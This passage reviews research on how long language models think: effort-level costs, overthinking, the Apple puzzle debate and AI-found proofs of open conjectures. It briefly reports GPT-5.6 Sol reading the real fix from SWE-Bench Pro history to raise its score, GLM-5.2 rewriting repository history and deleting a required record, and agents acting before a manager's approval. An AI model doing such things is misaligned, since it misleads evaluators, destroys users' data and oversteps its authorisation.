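A small average effect can also hide large effects on individual tasks, so the average alone is a poor guide to when thinking helps. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested 12 open-weight models on questions about the three-dimensional layout of images. Thinking raised the average score by only 0.9 points, but it raised scores by about 14 points on two of the tasks and lowered them by about 9 and 7 points on two others. The models had a budget of 1,024 tokens, so some of the losses may have come from reasoning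 that was cut off before it finished.

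## Experiments that vary how long a model thinks

Experiments that switch thinking on and off compare only two amounts of it. Researchers have also varied the amount in smaller steps to find out how much each increase helps and when further increases stop helping.

### The first curves

OpenAI's chart of o1's AIME accuracy against thinking time had a logarithmic time axis, so equal distances along it stood for equal multiples of computation. In August 2024, a month before o1, Snell and colleagues had published a similar pattern. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarises it as

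accuracy ≈ a · log(tokens) + b

On this curve, every doubling of the tokens adds the same number of points. If going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens adds five points, the next five points take another 2,000 tokens and the five after that take another 4,000.

Snell's group, however, studied repeated attempts at the same question and self-correction rather than longer chains of thought, according to *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025). *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns against treating such methods as interchangeable with longer thinking, because they need different amounts of computation and fail in different ways.

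Muennighoff and colleagues varied the length of a single chain of thought with their model s1. Software ended the model's thinking at a set limit and, if the model tried to stop early, added the word "Wait" so that it would continue. *s1* (2025) reports that the model got 57% on the 2024 AIME with 7,320 thinking tokens. The gains from longer thinking eventually flattened out. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes accuracy rising with length at first and then falling as the model starts to repeat itself.

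### Diminishing returns

A logarithmic curve rises forever, but no score can exceed 100%. Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu (2026), in *Keep, Customize, or Exit*, therefore used a curve with a ceiling. They made two models with 8 billion parameters think for set numbers of tokens on five mathematics and science benchmarks, and fitted the results to

Q(r) = D + A(1 − e^(−br))

Here r is the number of thinking tokens and Q(r) is the chance of a correct answer. D is the accuracy without thinking, A is the most that thinking can add, and b sets how quickly the gain runs out. For Qwen3-8B on the 2025 AIME, D was 0, A was 0.737 and b was 0.000113, which gives these values:

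| Thinking tokens | Accuracy on the fitted curve | Points added by the last 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 49.9% | 49.9 |
| 20,000 | 66.0% | 16.1 |
| 30,000 | 71.2% | 5.2 |
| 40,000 | 72.9% | 1.7 |

Each additional 10,000 tokens adds about a third as much as the previous 10,000. The gains level off much sooner on easier problems. On the GSM8K word problems, the same model gets half its possible gain from about 260 tokens, compared with about 6,100 on the AIME.

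The curve also shows when to stop. If a correct answer is worth v dollars and a token costs p dollars, thinking pays until the next token adds less value than it costs. Leaving out the cost of waiting, which Gundogan and colleagues include, this happens at

r = ln(vAb / p) / b

At a price of $10 per million tokens, Qwen3-8B should stop thinking after about 18,800 tokens if an AIME answer is worth $1, and after about 39,100 if it is worth $10. If the answer is worth only ten cents, even the first thinking token costs more than the value it adds.

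These figures come from two small models, and the researchers set how long the models thought. The formula also can't describe a loss of accuracy, because Q(r) always rises with r.

### Raising the effort level

Most customers of commercial models choose a named effort level and don't know how many tokens they will get. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, compared the effort levels of eight models, leaving out the max level on the four closed models because of its price. They used AIME 2026, the GPQA Diamond science questions and two tests of agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. One was Terminal-Bench, which has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The other was a sample of 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, in which an agent repairs or extends real software.

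The table gives the percentage solved by three of the models.

| Test | Model | None | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.3 | 75.7 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 96.7 |
| AIME 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.3 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| AIME 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.7 | 72.3 | 86.3 | 96.7 | 97.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.3 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 62.9 | 70.8 |
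| Terminal-Bench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, corrected | GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.9 | 47.7 | 47.7 | 52.3 | 56.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, corrected | GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 | 61.4 | 59.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, corrected | Claude Sonnet 5 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 52.3 | 47.7 | 50.0 |

On the mathematics exam, the two GPT models gained most when effort rose from none to low. Sonnet 5 did better with no thinking than at low effort, perhaps because it could still write out its steps in the answer.

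The original files in SWE-Bench Pro included each project's history, which contained the real fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh, and its score rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. In the "corrected" version, Sun's group removed the history and restricted internet access, and the model scored 59.1% at both levels. The sample is too small to rule out that more effort modestly improved problem solving, but much of the original gain probably came from looking up the answer more often.

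Newer models also differ in how much they gain from higher effort. In *CoworkerBench*, Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a simulated working day at a company where other language models played the coworkers. They ran nine models at low effort and at a higher level, usually max, on 100 tasks with three attempts each. At the higher level, the success rate rose by 26.3 percentage points for Claude Opus 5.5 and by 13.5 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The other seven models gained between 1.7 and 8.7 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Claude Fable 5.2 gained 8.7 points, while its cost per run rose from $1.05 to $7.54.

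With more effort, agents failed to do something the task required 30% less often, but they did things they should have refrained from, such as offering an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had agreed to it, only 10% less often.

Token counts are a poor measure of how models compare in ability. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged six reasoning tokens for a day's work and succeeded 55.1% of the time, while Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort used 41,299 and succeeded 55.3% of the time.

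How much a model gains from thinking longer also depends on how hard the task is for it. In *AutoformBench* (2026), models translate advanced mathematics into a form that a computer can check. Reducing the effort to medium cut GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 58.9% to 33.4%, while a lower setting had little effect on Claude Fable 5. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 on two programming tasks at five effort levels. It got full marks every time, so extra effort could not improve its score. One of the tasks, a business accounting system, took 204 seconds and $1.00 at low effort and 1,464 seconds and $4.79 at max.

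### Paying more for the same result

To measure waste, Sun and colleagues looked only at tasks that a model solved at every effort level. On these tasks, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. They conclude that the effort setting works more like a fixed multiplier than a budget the model draws on when a task is hard.

Thinking tokens are only part of the extra cost for agents. An agent calls the model again after each action, and each call includes the record of the work so far. On software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, the average number of calls rose from 14.7 at low effort to 28.4 at xhigh. The charge for input rose from $0.17 to $0.60, and the total charge rose from $0.27 to $1.24.

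Turning reasoning off can cost more for the same reason. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna made an average of 21.5 calls, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much. The savings on thinking tokens were outweighed by the added cost of reprocessing its own history.

Failed attempts also add to the cost. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a test in which agents must work out how their tools work, divides all the tokens an agent generates, including those from failed attempts, by the number of tasks it solves. In one comparison, low effort used the most tokens per solved task, at 13,274, compared with 9,741 at medium effort and 11,652 at high.

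At higher effort, all eight models in Sun's study also checked their work more on the corrected software tasks, both on those they passed and on those they failed. More checking doesn't help if the agent checks the wrong thing. When GLM-5.2 had to remove sensitive material from a code repository, it passed at lower effort, but at maximum effort it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a record that the test required it to keep.

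### Lost tasks and chance

A model can fail tasks at a higher reasoning level that it solved at a lower one, even when its average score rises. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to xhigh on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73 of 89. All eight models failed at least one task at their highest level that they had solved at their lowest.

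Even if effort made no difference, a model would sometimes fail at a higher level on a task it had solved at a lower one. If it has an 80% chance of solving a task at either level, this will happen 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of the time. Sun's group ran each agent task only once at each level. Going from high to xhigh, Sol failed eight tasks it had solved and solved five it had failed. If each of these 13 changes were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur more than half the time, so the drop from 76 to 73 isn't evidence that xhigh is worse than high.

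As a check, Sun and colleagues analysed published results for five of their models on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks, each run four times at every effort level. They counted a task as lost only if the model solved it at least once at one level and failed all four runs at the next. Losses occurred between every pair of neighbouring levels, but at about the rate expected by chance. On tasks solved at every level they compared, however, the average cost rose with each step in effort for all five models.

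Even average costs can be misleading when the sample is small. For *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) sent Claude Sonnet 5 the 30 problems of AIME 2026 five times with effort set to high and five times with no effort setting. Anthropic's documentation says the model uses high effort by default, so the two kinds of request should have been equivalent. Yet calls with the explicit setting cost about 15% more on average ($0.0803 against $0.0700), and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. Accuracy was 92.7% with the setting and 91.3% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

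The median call cost almost the same in both groups ($0.0417 and $0.0409), and a few very long workings account for most of the gap in the averages. Anthropic's servers might treat the two requests differently in an undocumented way. The order might also have mattered, because Moon always put the explicit request first in the queue. The gap may also be luck, since a 95% interval misses the true value about one time in twenty. Moon had fixed the problems, the scoring and the statistical plan in advance, so this result wasn't picked from many comparisons. If requests with the same documented effort can differ by 15%, we can't learn much from a study of this size about a similar difference between two neighbouring effort levels.

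### Starting low and trying again

Sun and colleagues asked models to choose an effort level after reading the task description, but the models' choices did not consistently beat random ones. A simpler policy, which they call naïve laddering, worked better. The model first tries the task at its lowest reasoning level. If the result fails a check, the model starts again at its highest level, and the user pays for both attempts.

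Suppose every task is tried at low effort first, and only the failures are retried at high effort. If a low-effort attempt costs a quarter as much as a high-effort one and solves 60% of tasks, the other 40% need a second attempt, and the average cost is 0.25 + 0.40 = 0.65 times that of always using high effort. If low effort costs 30% as much but solves only 20% of tasks, the average is 0.30 + 0.80 = 1.10 times, so starting at low effort costs more. Both calculations assume that all tasks cost about the same. If the tasks that fail at low effort are also the most expensive ones at high effort, the saving shrinks.

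The median saving across the eight models, compared with always using the highest level, was 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA Diamond and 15.5% on the corrected software tasks. On Terminal-Bench, costs fell for four models and rose for the other four. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 83.0% to 88.6% while its cost fell by 17.4%. DeepSeek V4 Flash also solved more tasks, but its cost rose by 88.3%.

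Laddering matched or beat a single attempt at the top level in every test, but this was almost guaranteed, because it keeps every success from the low attempt and retries each failure at the top level. The DeepSWE results allow a fairer comparison, in which every policy gets two attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 59.6% of tasks with two low attempts, 76.8% with a low attempt followed by one at xhigh, and 79.9% with two at xhigh, at average costs of $1.69, $3.80 and $6.04 respectively. Laddering's success rate was therefore about three percentage points lower than that of two xhigh attempts, and its cost was 37% lower.

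All these figures depend on a reliable way to check answers, and the experiments used the benchmarks' own graders. A programmer with a good set of tests may have a comparable check, but someone who asks for legal advice doesn't. Even professional checks contain mistakes. Liu and colleagues found 28 faults in their grading programs while building the programming benchmark on which they ran Opus 5. Twenty-four of these rejected correct work, which under laddering would trigger an unnecessary and expensive second attempt. Two accepted wrong work, which would end the process with a bad result.

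### Putting a price on waiting

The user's time can cost more than the tokens. Sun and colleagues add it to the bill with

full cost = model charges + w × N / (3600 × s)

where w is an hourly wage, N is the number of tokens generated and s is the number of tokens per second. They use $33.54, the average American hourly wage. At 100 tokens per second, an agent that generates 30,000 tokens keeps someone waiting for five minutes, which costs about $2.80.

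For the software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every level, including the cost of the user's waiting time raises the average cost at xhigh from $1.24 to $4.62. Waiting made up between 58% and 98% of the total cost across the agent tasks, and over 80% at each setting compared for GPT-5.6 Terra on Terminal-Bench. Laddering reduced charges for Terra's users by 4.8%, and reduced the total cost, including their time, by 19.5%.

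The formula assumes that the user does nothing else until the agent finishes. People who do other work during a long task lose less, though Sun's group notes that switching between tasks has drawbacks of its own. But the formula leaves out the time an agent spends waiting for its tools or in a queue, so someone who does sit and watch may lose more than the formula estimates.

### Overthinking

Reasoning models often keep working after they have found the answer. In an extreme example from *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024), QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, worked out 13 solutions in a single response. QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 usually produced two to four solutions per problem, and both tended to produce more for easier problems. The later solutions improved accuracy little.

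Models still tend to keep thinking after their accuracy peaks. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measured how accurate six models' answers would have been if they had stopped at successive points in their thinking. On average, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after the point of highest accuracy. By the end, accuracy had fallen between 5.6 and 13.4 percentage points below that peak, depending on the model. Most late steps had no effect on accuracy, but among those that did, decreases became more common relative to increases.

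A model can't recover all of those points by stopping earlier, because the researchers found the peak only after seeing the results. When accuracy varies partly by chance, the highest of many measurements will also be somewhat above the true value.

Comparing long answers with short ones can also exaggerate the harm of longer thinking. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a finding that wrong responses used 225% more tokens than right ones on hard problems. But models write more when a problem is difficult for them, so long answers would be wrong more often even if the extra thinking helped. To show that longer thinking does harm, an experiment has to vary the amount of thinking on the same questions.

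In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema and colleagues varied how long models think on tasks designed to make them less accurate as they think longer, including simple counting questions padded with irrelevant details. They were concerned that training might encourage models to spend more and more computation in the wrong way. Because they designed the tasks to reduce accuracy, the results show that longer thinking can make models less accurate, but not how often it does in ordinary use.

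The 2026 models rarely seem to get worse overall with more effort, though their accuracy can still fall on particular tasks. On AIME 2026, seven of Sun's eight models scored highest, or tied for highest, at their top effort level. The exception, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fell from 97.3% at high to 95.3% at max, a drop small enough to be due to chance. None of the nine models in the simulated company did worse at the higher level.

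*CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that more reasoning effort helped one model and hurt another on the same 200 questions. Each question shows seven images from inside a physical apparatus, and the model must work out which controls someone outside operated at each of six steps. Going from low to high effort raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 15.5% to 8.0%, or from 31 correct answers to 16.

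Sol did not improve on every kind of question either. Its score rose from 40% to 100% on swinging pendulums but fell from 70% to 50% on patterns of stress in a transparent material. There were only ten questions of each kind, so the fall amounts to two answers. Lin and colleagues suggest that a model thinking for longer may pick up more details in the images, misread some of them, and carry those errors through the rest of its reasoning. Some of Gemini's longer reasoning may also have reached the limit on output tokens, which was initially the same at both levels.

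## Puzzles and unsolved problems: reasoning or recall?

A model that answers a question correctly may have worked out the answer, or it may have seen the question during training. Exam scores don't easily show which happened. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) notes that models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 exam, although human contestants did better in 2025. The 2024 problems had been online for longer, so recall may have raised the models' 2024 scores.

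Puzzles avoid part of this difficulty because a researcher can make them larger without changing the rules. Open research problems avoid more of it because there is no known answer for the model to remember. In 2025, leading reasoning models failed at a children's puzzle with eight discs, but in 2026 newer models settled conjectures that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

### Four puzzles of adjustable size

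Shojaee and colleagues, who worked at Apple, used four puzzles:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopover. Only one disc may move at a time, and never onto a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping:** n red and n blue checkers stand in a row with one gap between the colours. They must change sides by sliding into the gap or jumping over one checker of the other colour, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
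- **River Crossing:** n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of lettered blocks, moving only the top block of a stack each time.

The researchers ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked each move, and an attempt failed if it contained a single illegal move.

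On the smallest puzzles, the models without thinking matched or beat the thinking models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, thinking gave a clear advantage. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to almost zero, so thinking only delayed the collapse. In Tower of Hanoi, the collapse came at seven or eight discs, which need 127 and 255 moves.

The amount of thinking rose with puzzle size, then began to fall near the point of collapse, although the models were mostly far below their token limit. The pattern was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities and that there was a basic limit to how their thinking scales.

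The number of moves a puzzle required did not reliably predict whether a model could solve it. Claude with thinking solved Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. It failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, making its first mistake as early as the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples of larger river crossings because these are rare on the web. If so, recall was an important part of the models' success at Tower of Hanoi.

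*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment that Claude Opus largely wrote, gives another explanation. In Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule determines each move, while the other puzzles may require a search among many possible moves. The Blocks World prompt also asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than a solution of any length.

### Did the models run out of room?

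Lawsen's main objection was that the models couldn't fit their answers into the output limit. A move takes about ten tokens to write, so 12 discs need around 41,000 tokens and 13 discs need around 82,000, more than the models were allowed. Lawsen also cites a replication in which a model broke off its list "to avoid making this too long". An early draft of Lawsen's comment put the limit at only six or seven discs because of a wrong assumption about how the models write out their moves. Lawsen later corrected this.

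The objection holds for the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues removed everything above 12 discs from their results. It doesn't explain the collapse at eight discs, where the full list of moves takes about 2,550 tokens. With eight discs, the first illegal move typically came after 40 or 50 of the 255 moves. Cutting the output short to save space would leave the list unfinished, but it wouldn't explain why a model put a large disc on a small one.

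Two replications support Apple's side on this point. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models had 30,000 tokens for each Tower of Hanoi solution and never ran out, which suggests that the token limit was not the main constraint. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position it had reached. Gemini still failed consistently with about eight or more discs.

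The fall in effort is harder to interpret. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also found that Gemini used fewer tokens per request once the puzzle was too hard. But when two copies of the model took turns, token use stayed high, and the copies moved discs back and forth without reaching the goal. So the drop depends on the set-up, and a model that stops early on a task it can't finish may simply be saving tokens.

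### The impossible river crossings

Lawsen also found that the Apple group had mistakenly tested unsolvable versions of River Crossing and counted them as failures. With three seats in the boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The corrected paper leaves these cases out. Shojaee and colleagues reply that their conclusion stands because the models already collapsed at three pairs, which is solvable.

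Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable cases of the river-crossing puzzle. The Apple group's models had failed at three pairs with a two-seat boat, but Gemini had little trouble with two seats, so not all reasoning models fail that early. Gemini struggled most with four or five pairs and three seats, where there are very few valid solutions. With four seats, it reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs.

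That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because with four seats one pair can stay in the boat and fetch the others one pair at a time, which takes 197 almost identical crossings. Still, the result shows that a 2025 model could write nearly 200 correct moves in a row.

### Writing a program instead of the moves

Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, which has 32,767 moves. Each program took under 5,000 tokens. Nearly all were correct, so the models could evidently produce the method, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics.

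Shojaee and colleagues answer that the program is a textbook example and was probably in the training data, so writing it doesn't require much reasoning. They compare the objection to a student who complains about doing integrals by hand because software could do them. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands. Their point about recall is a good one, because a model could pass this test from memory more easily than any other test in the dispute.

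They also tried putting an algorithm in the prompt, and the models collapsed at about the same sizes. They concluded that the models couldn't reliably follow logical steps. But the models probably already knew the Tower of Hanoi algorithm, so the prompt added little. For Checker Jumping, the algorithm was a general search procedure of trying moves and backing out of dead ends, so the model still had to find the solution itself.

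Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* agrees with Apple and calls the chances of such models reaching human-level general intelligence "truly remote". But it acknowledges that many people also make mistakes with eight discs.

### How small errors add up

If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, and one mistake ends the attempt, it completes t moves with probability pᵗ. The table applies this to Tower of Hanoi.

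| Discs | Moves | Success at 99% per move | At 99.9% | At 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0% | 1.7% | 66% |

Each extra disc doubles the number of moves, so a small, steady error rate can look like a sudden collapse. A model with 99% accuracy per move would solve most five-disc puzzles but hardly any nine-disc ones, even though its reasoning had not changed.

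A steady error rate doesn't fully account for Apple's results, though. If Claude's near-perfect score at five discs was 95%, it got about 99.8% of moves right. At that rate it would have solved eight discs roughly 66% of the time, but its actual score was close to zero. It must have made more mistakes per move on the larger puzzle.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to ask how long a task a model can finish with a given chance of success, s:

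H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that is 99% accurate on each step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy the figure is about 690 steps, and at 99.99% it is about 6,900. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a test of single steps, lets the model complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

Sinha and colleagues argue that critics have mistaken failures of execution for failures of reasoning. To test execution without any need for planning, they gave models a list of words, each with a number. On each turn, they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Qwen3-32B, with thinking off, was almost always right on the first turn, but by the fifteenth it had made a mistake in more than half of the runs.

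The models also became less accurate from turn to turn. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues put wrong totals into the conversation history. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made at turn 100. Larger models without thinking had the same weakness. Qwen3 models with thinking on were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training by reward may explain this, or the software may have helped by removing the earlier thinking, so that the model worked out each turn afresh.

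The group then measured how many numbers a model could add correctly in a single reply at least 80% of the time. Without written steps, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't get past six. DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about 99.99% accuracy per step, enough to solve a ten-disc Hanoi puzzle nine times out of ten. But a model can add numbers in any order and in parallel, while each Hanoi move depends on the position before it, so the accuracy may not carry over.

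### Newer models on the old puzzles

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave GPT-5.2, o4-mini and two open-weight models a winning strategy for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. In one version, they showed the model only the current position in each call and asked it for one move and the resulting position.

Mistakes in Checker Jumping were concentrated in a few positions. On the largest boards, GPT-5.2 and o4-mini got some of these wrong more than half the time and made almost no errors elsewhere. Usually they had chosen a correct move but miscounted a long row of identical checkers when writing out the new position, which is a copying error rather than a planning error. Tower of Hanoi discs are numbered, which makes copying easier, and o4-mini's error rate stayed at or below 8% on every move in puzzles with up to 12 discs.

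When errors are scattered, a majority vote among several answers can remove them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports using separate calls and voting to complete Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake.

Voting doesn't help when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, as in the difficult Checker Jumping positions. With 13 checkers on each side, o4-mini never succeeded, even with voting. Pushkin and Abbé then had it look eight moves ahead wherever its answers disagreed, and combined predictions that started from neighbouring positions. Its success rate rose to 76%. GPT-5.2 reached 80% with 17 checkers on each side, using about 43 million tokens for each 323-move solution.

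Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of its puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. On most tasks both reached higher levels than older models, but their accuracy still collapsed eventually. Utsho and colleagues argue that a model that really understood an algorithm would get worse gradually, and that an abrupt collapse points to pattern matching. The arithmetic above counts against that argument, since even a constant error rate produces an abrupt fall in Tower of Hanoi.

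Some of these failures may have had causes other than poor reasoning. Utsho and colleagues counted any formatting fault as a failure and did not raise the token limit for harder puzzles. Only two of the six models solved even the easiest Sudoku, possibly in part because of trouble with the required format. The newest models in these puzzle studies date from late 2025, several releases before GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

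### Altered and unfamiliar problems

Another way to detect recall is to change a familiar problem slightly. *GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 paper by Mirzadeh and colleagues, including several of the Apple puzzle researchers, changed the names and numbers in GSM8K word problems. Scores fell, and adding an irrelevant remark lowered them further. Most of the models tested were non-reasoning models that are now long out of date.

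Outsiders can't know exactly what was in a commercial model's training data. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch in an artificial environment. They then changed the task, the length of the reasoning or the format of the question. The models' written reasoning, which the researchers called "a brittle mirage", broke down once the questions differed enough from the training examples.

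This is good evidence about those models, because the researchers controlled all of their training data. It is weaker evidence about large models, which are trained on a wide range of text that may include related examples.

ARC-AGI-3 tests larger models on unfamiliar tasks. It consists of small interactive environments, and at least two people have solved each one without special training. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how the two models failed. In one environment, GPT-5.5 noticed that objects were mirrored but kept treating the game as Tetris, Frogger, Pong or Tower of Hanoi, apparently misled by its memory of familiar games. Opus 4.7 tended to settle confidently on a wrong theory.

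Those failures no longer show what the best models can do. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

### Problems with no answer to remember

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than n. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the result the first historically significant proof by an AI model.

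The proof gives arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for infinitely many values of n and some fixed δ above zero, according to the OpenAI statement quoted in the forum thread *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*. Erdős's conjecture required the extra exponent to shrink towards zero as n grows, so any fixed δ above zero disproves it. The original proof gave no value for δ, and mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

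Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* says the result would merit publication in a top journal even if humans alone had produced it. In a commentary OpenAI requested, the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that no earlier AI proof had come close to that standard.

In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems exactly. Aaronson reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

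On December 2 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The question is whether every bounded linear operator on a certain infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller closed part of the space into itself. Claude's counterexample shows that the answer is no. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that month that computer proof checkers had accepted a formal version.

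### A counterexample short enough to check

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant describes how the map stretches or squeezes space around each point. If it isn't zero at a point, the map sends nearby points to different places, so it is reversible close to that point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map is reversible. Terence Tao gives the exact statement in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026).

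This is true when there is only one number. A polynomial with the same non-zero slope everywhere is a straight line, such as 2x + 3, which never gives the same result for two different inputs.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample on X that he had found with Claude Fable 5, as Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* recounts. It turns three numbers, x, y and z, into three others:

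- F₁ = y²(3xy + 4)(xy + 1) + z(xy + 1)³
- F₂ = 3xy²(3xy + 4) + 3xz(xy + 1)² + y
- F₃ = 2x − x³z − 3x²y

Baez (2026) explains that the determinant is −2 everywhere, so the map meets the conjecture's condition. But the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0).

The first coordinate, F₁, shows how this happens. At (0, 0, −1/4), F₁ reduces to z, which is −1/4. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so F₁ is 9/4 × (−1/2) × (−1/2) + 13/2 × (−1/8), or 9/16 − 13/16, again −1/4. Someone who knows only the result can't tell which of the three points it came from, so the map has no inverse.

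Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the counterexample with the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find it.

Claude could not have remembered an answer that nobody had published. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) describes asking Claude a day or two later what mathematicians had believed about the conjecture. Claude replied that no counterexample existed. But the methods behind such results need not be new. A model may have learned all of them from its training text and still have been the first to combine them in the right way.

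### From a correct result to how the model found it

Anyone can check the Jacobian counterexample without knowing how Claude found it. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, complain that the AI didn't explain its answer. They could explain which combinations of x, y and z appear in the formulas, but not the numbers in front of them. Even long written reasoning might leave out what mattered, and only experiments that change the written steps can test whether the answer depends on them.

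These results also do not isolate the effect of training for reasoning, because nobody has published a matching attempt by the same model with thinking off, or by its base model with as many tries. People also contributed, and the Jacobian announcement credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question.

The number of failed attempts is also mostly unknown. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that, after the model solved ten open problems in August, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said it had also tried other major problems without success. A list of solved problems therefore shows what a model can do at its best, but not how often it succeeds.

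The difference in scoring helps explain how models can fail at a children's puzzle and still produce new mathematics. In the Apple tests, one slip among 255 moves counted as complete failure, and the models could not use a program to make the moves for them. A person who understands the puzzle might fail under the same rules, so the models' failure doesn't prove that they can't reason. By contrast, someone looking for a counterexample can make any number of mistakes, as long as one candidate passes the final check.

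## Do the written steps produce the answer?

When a model writes a long working and then a correct answer, the working may have produced the answer, or it may only have accompanied it. Researchers have tested this by altering the written steps, by training models on wrong ones and by looking inside the network. Debates about the results often run three questions together:

- Do the extra tokens change the answer?
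- Does their meaning matter, or would dots do as well?
- Do they truthfully report how the model reached the answer? Researchers call this faithfulness.

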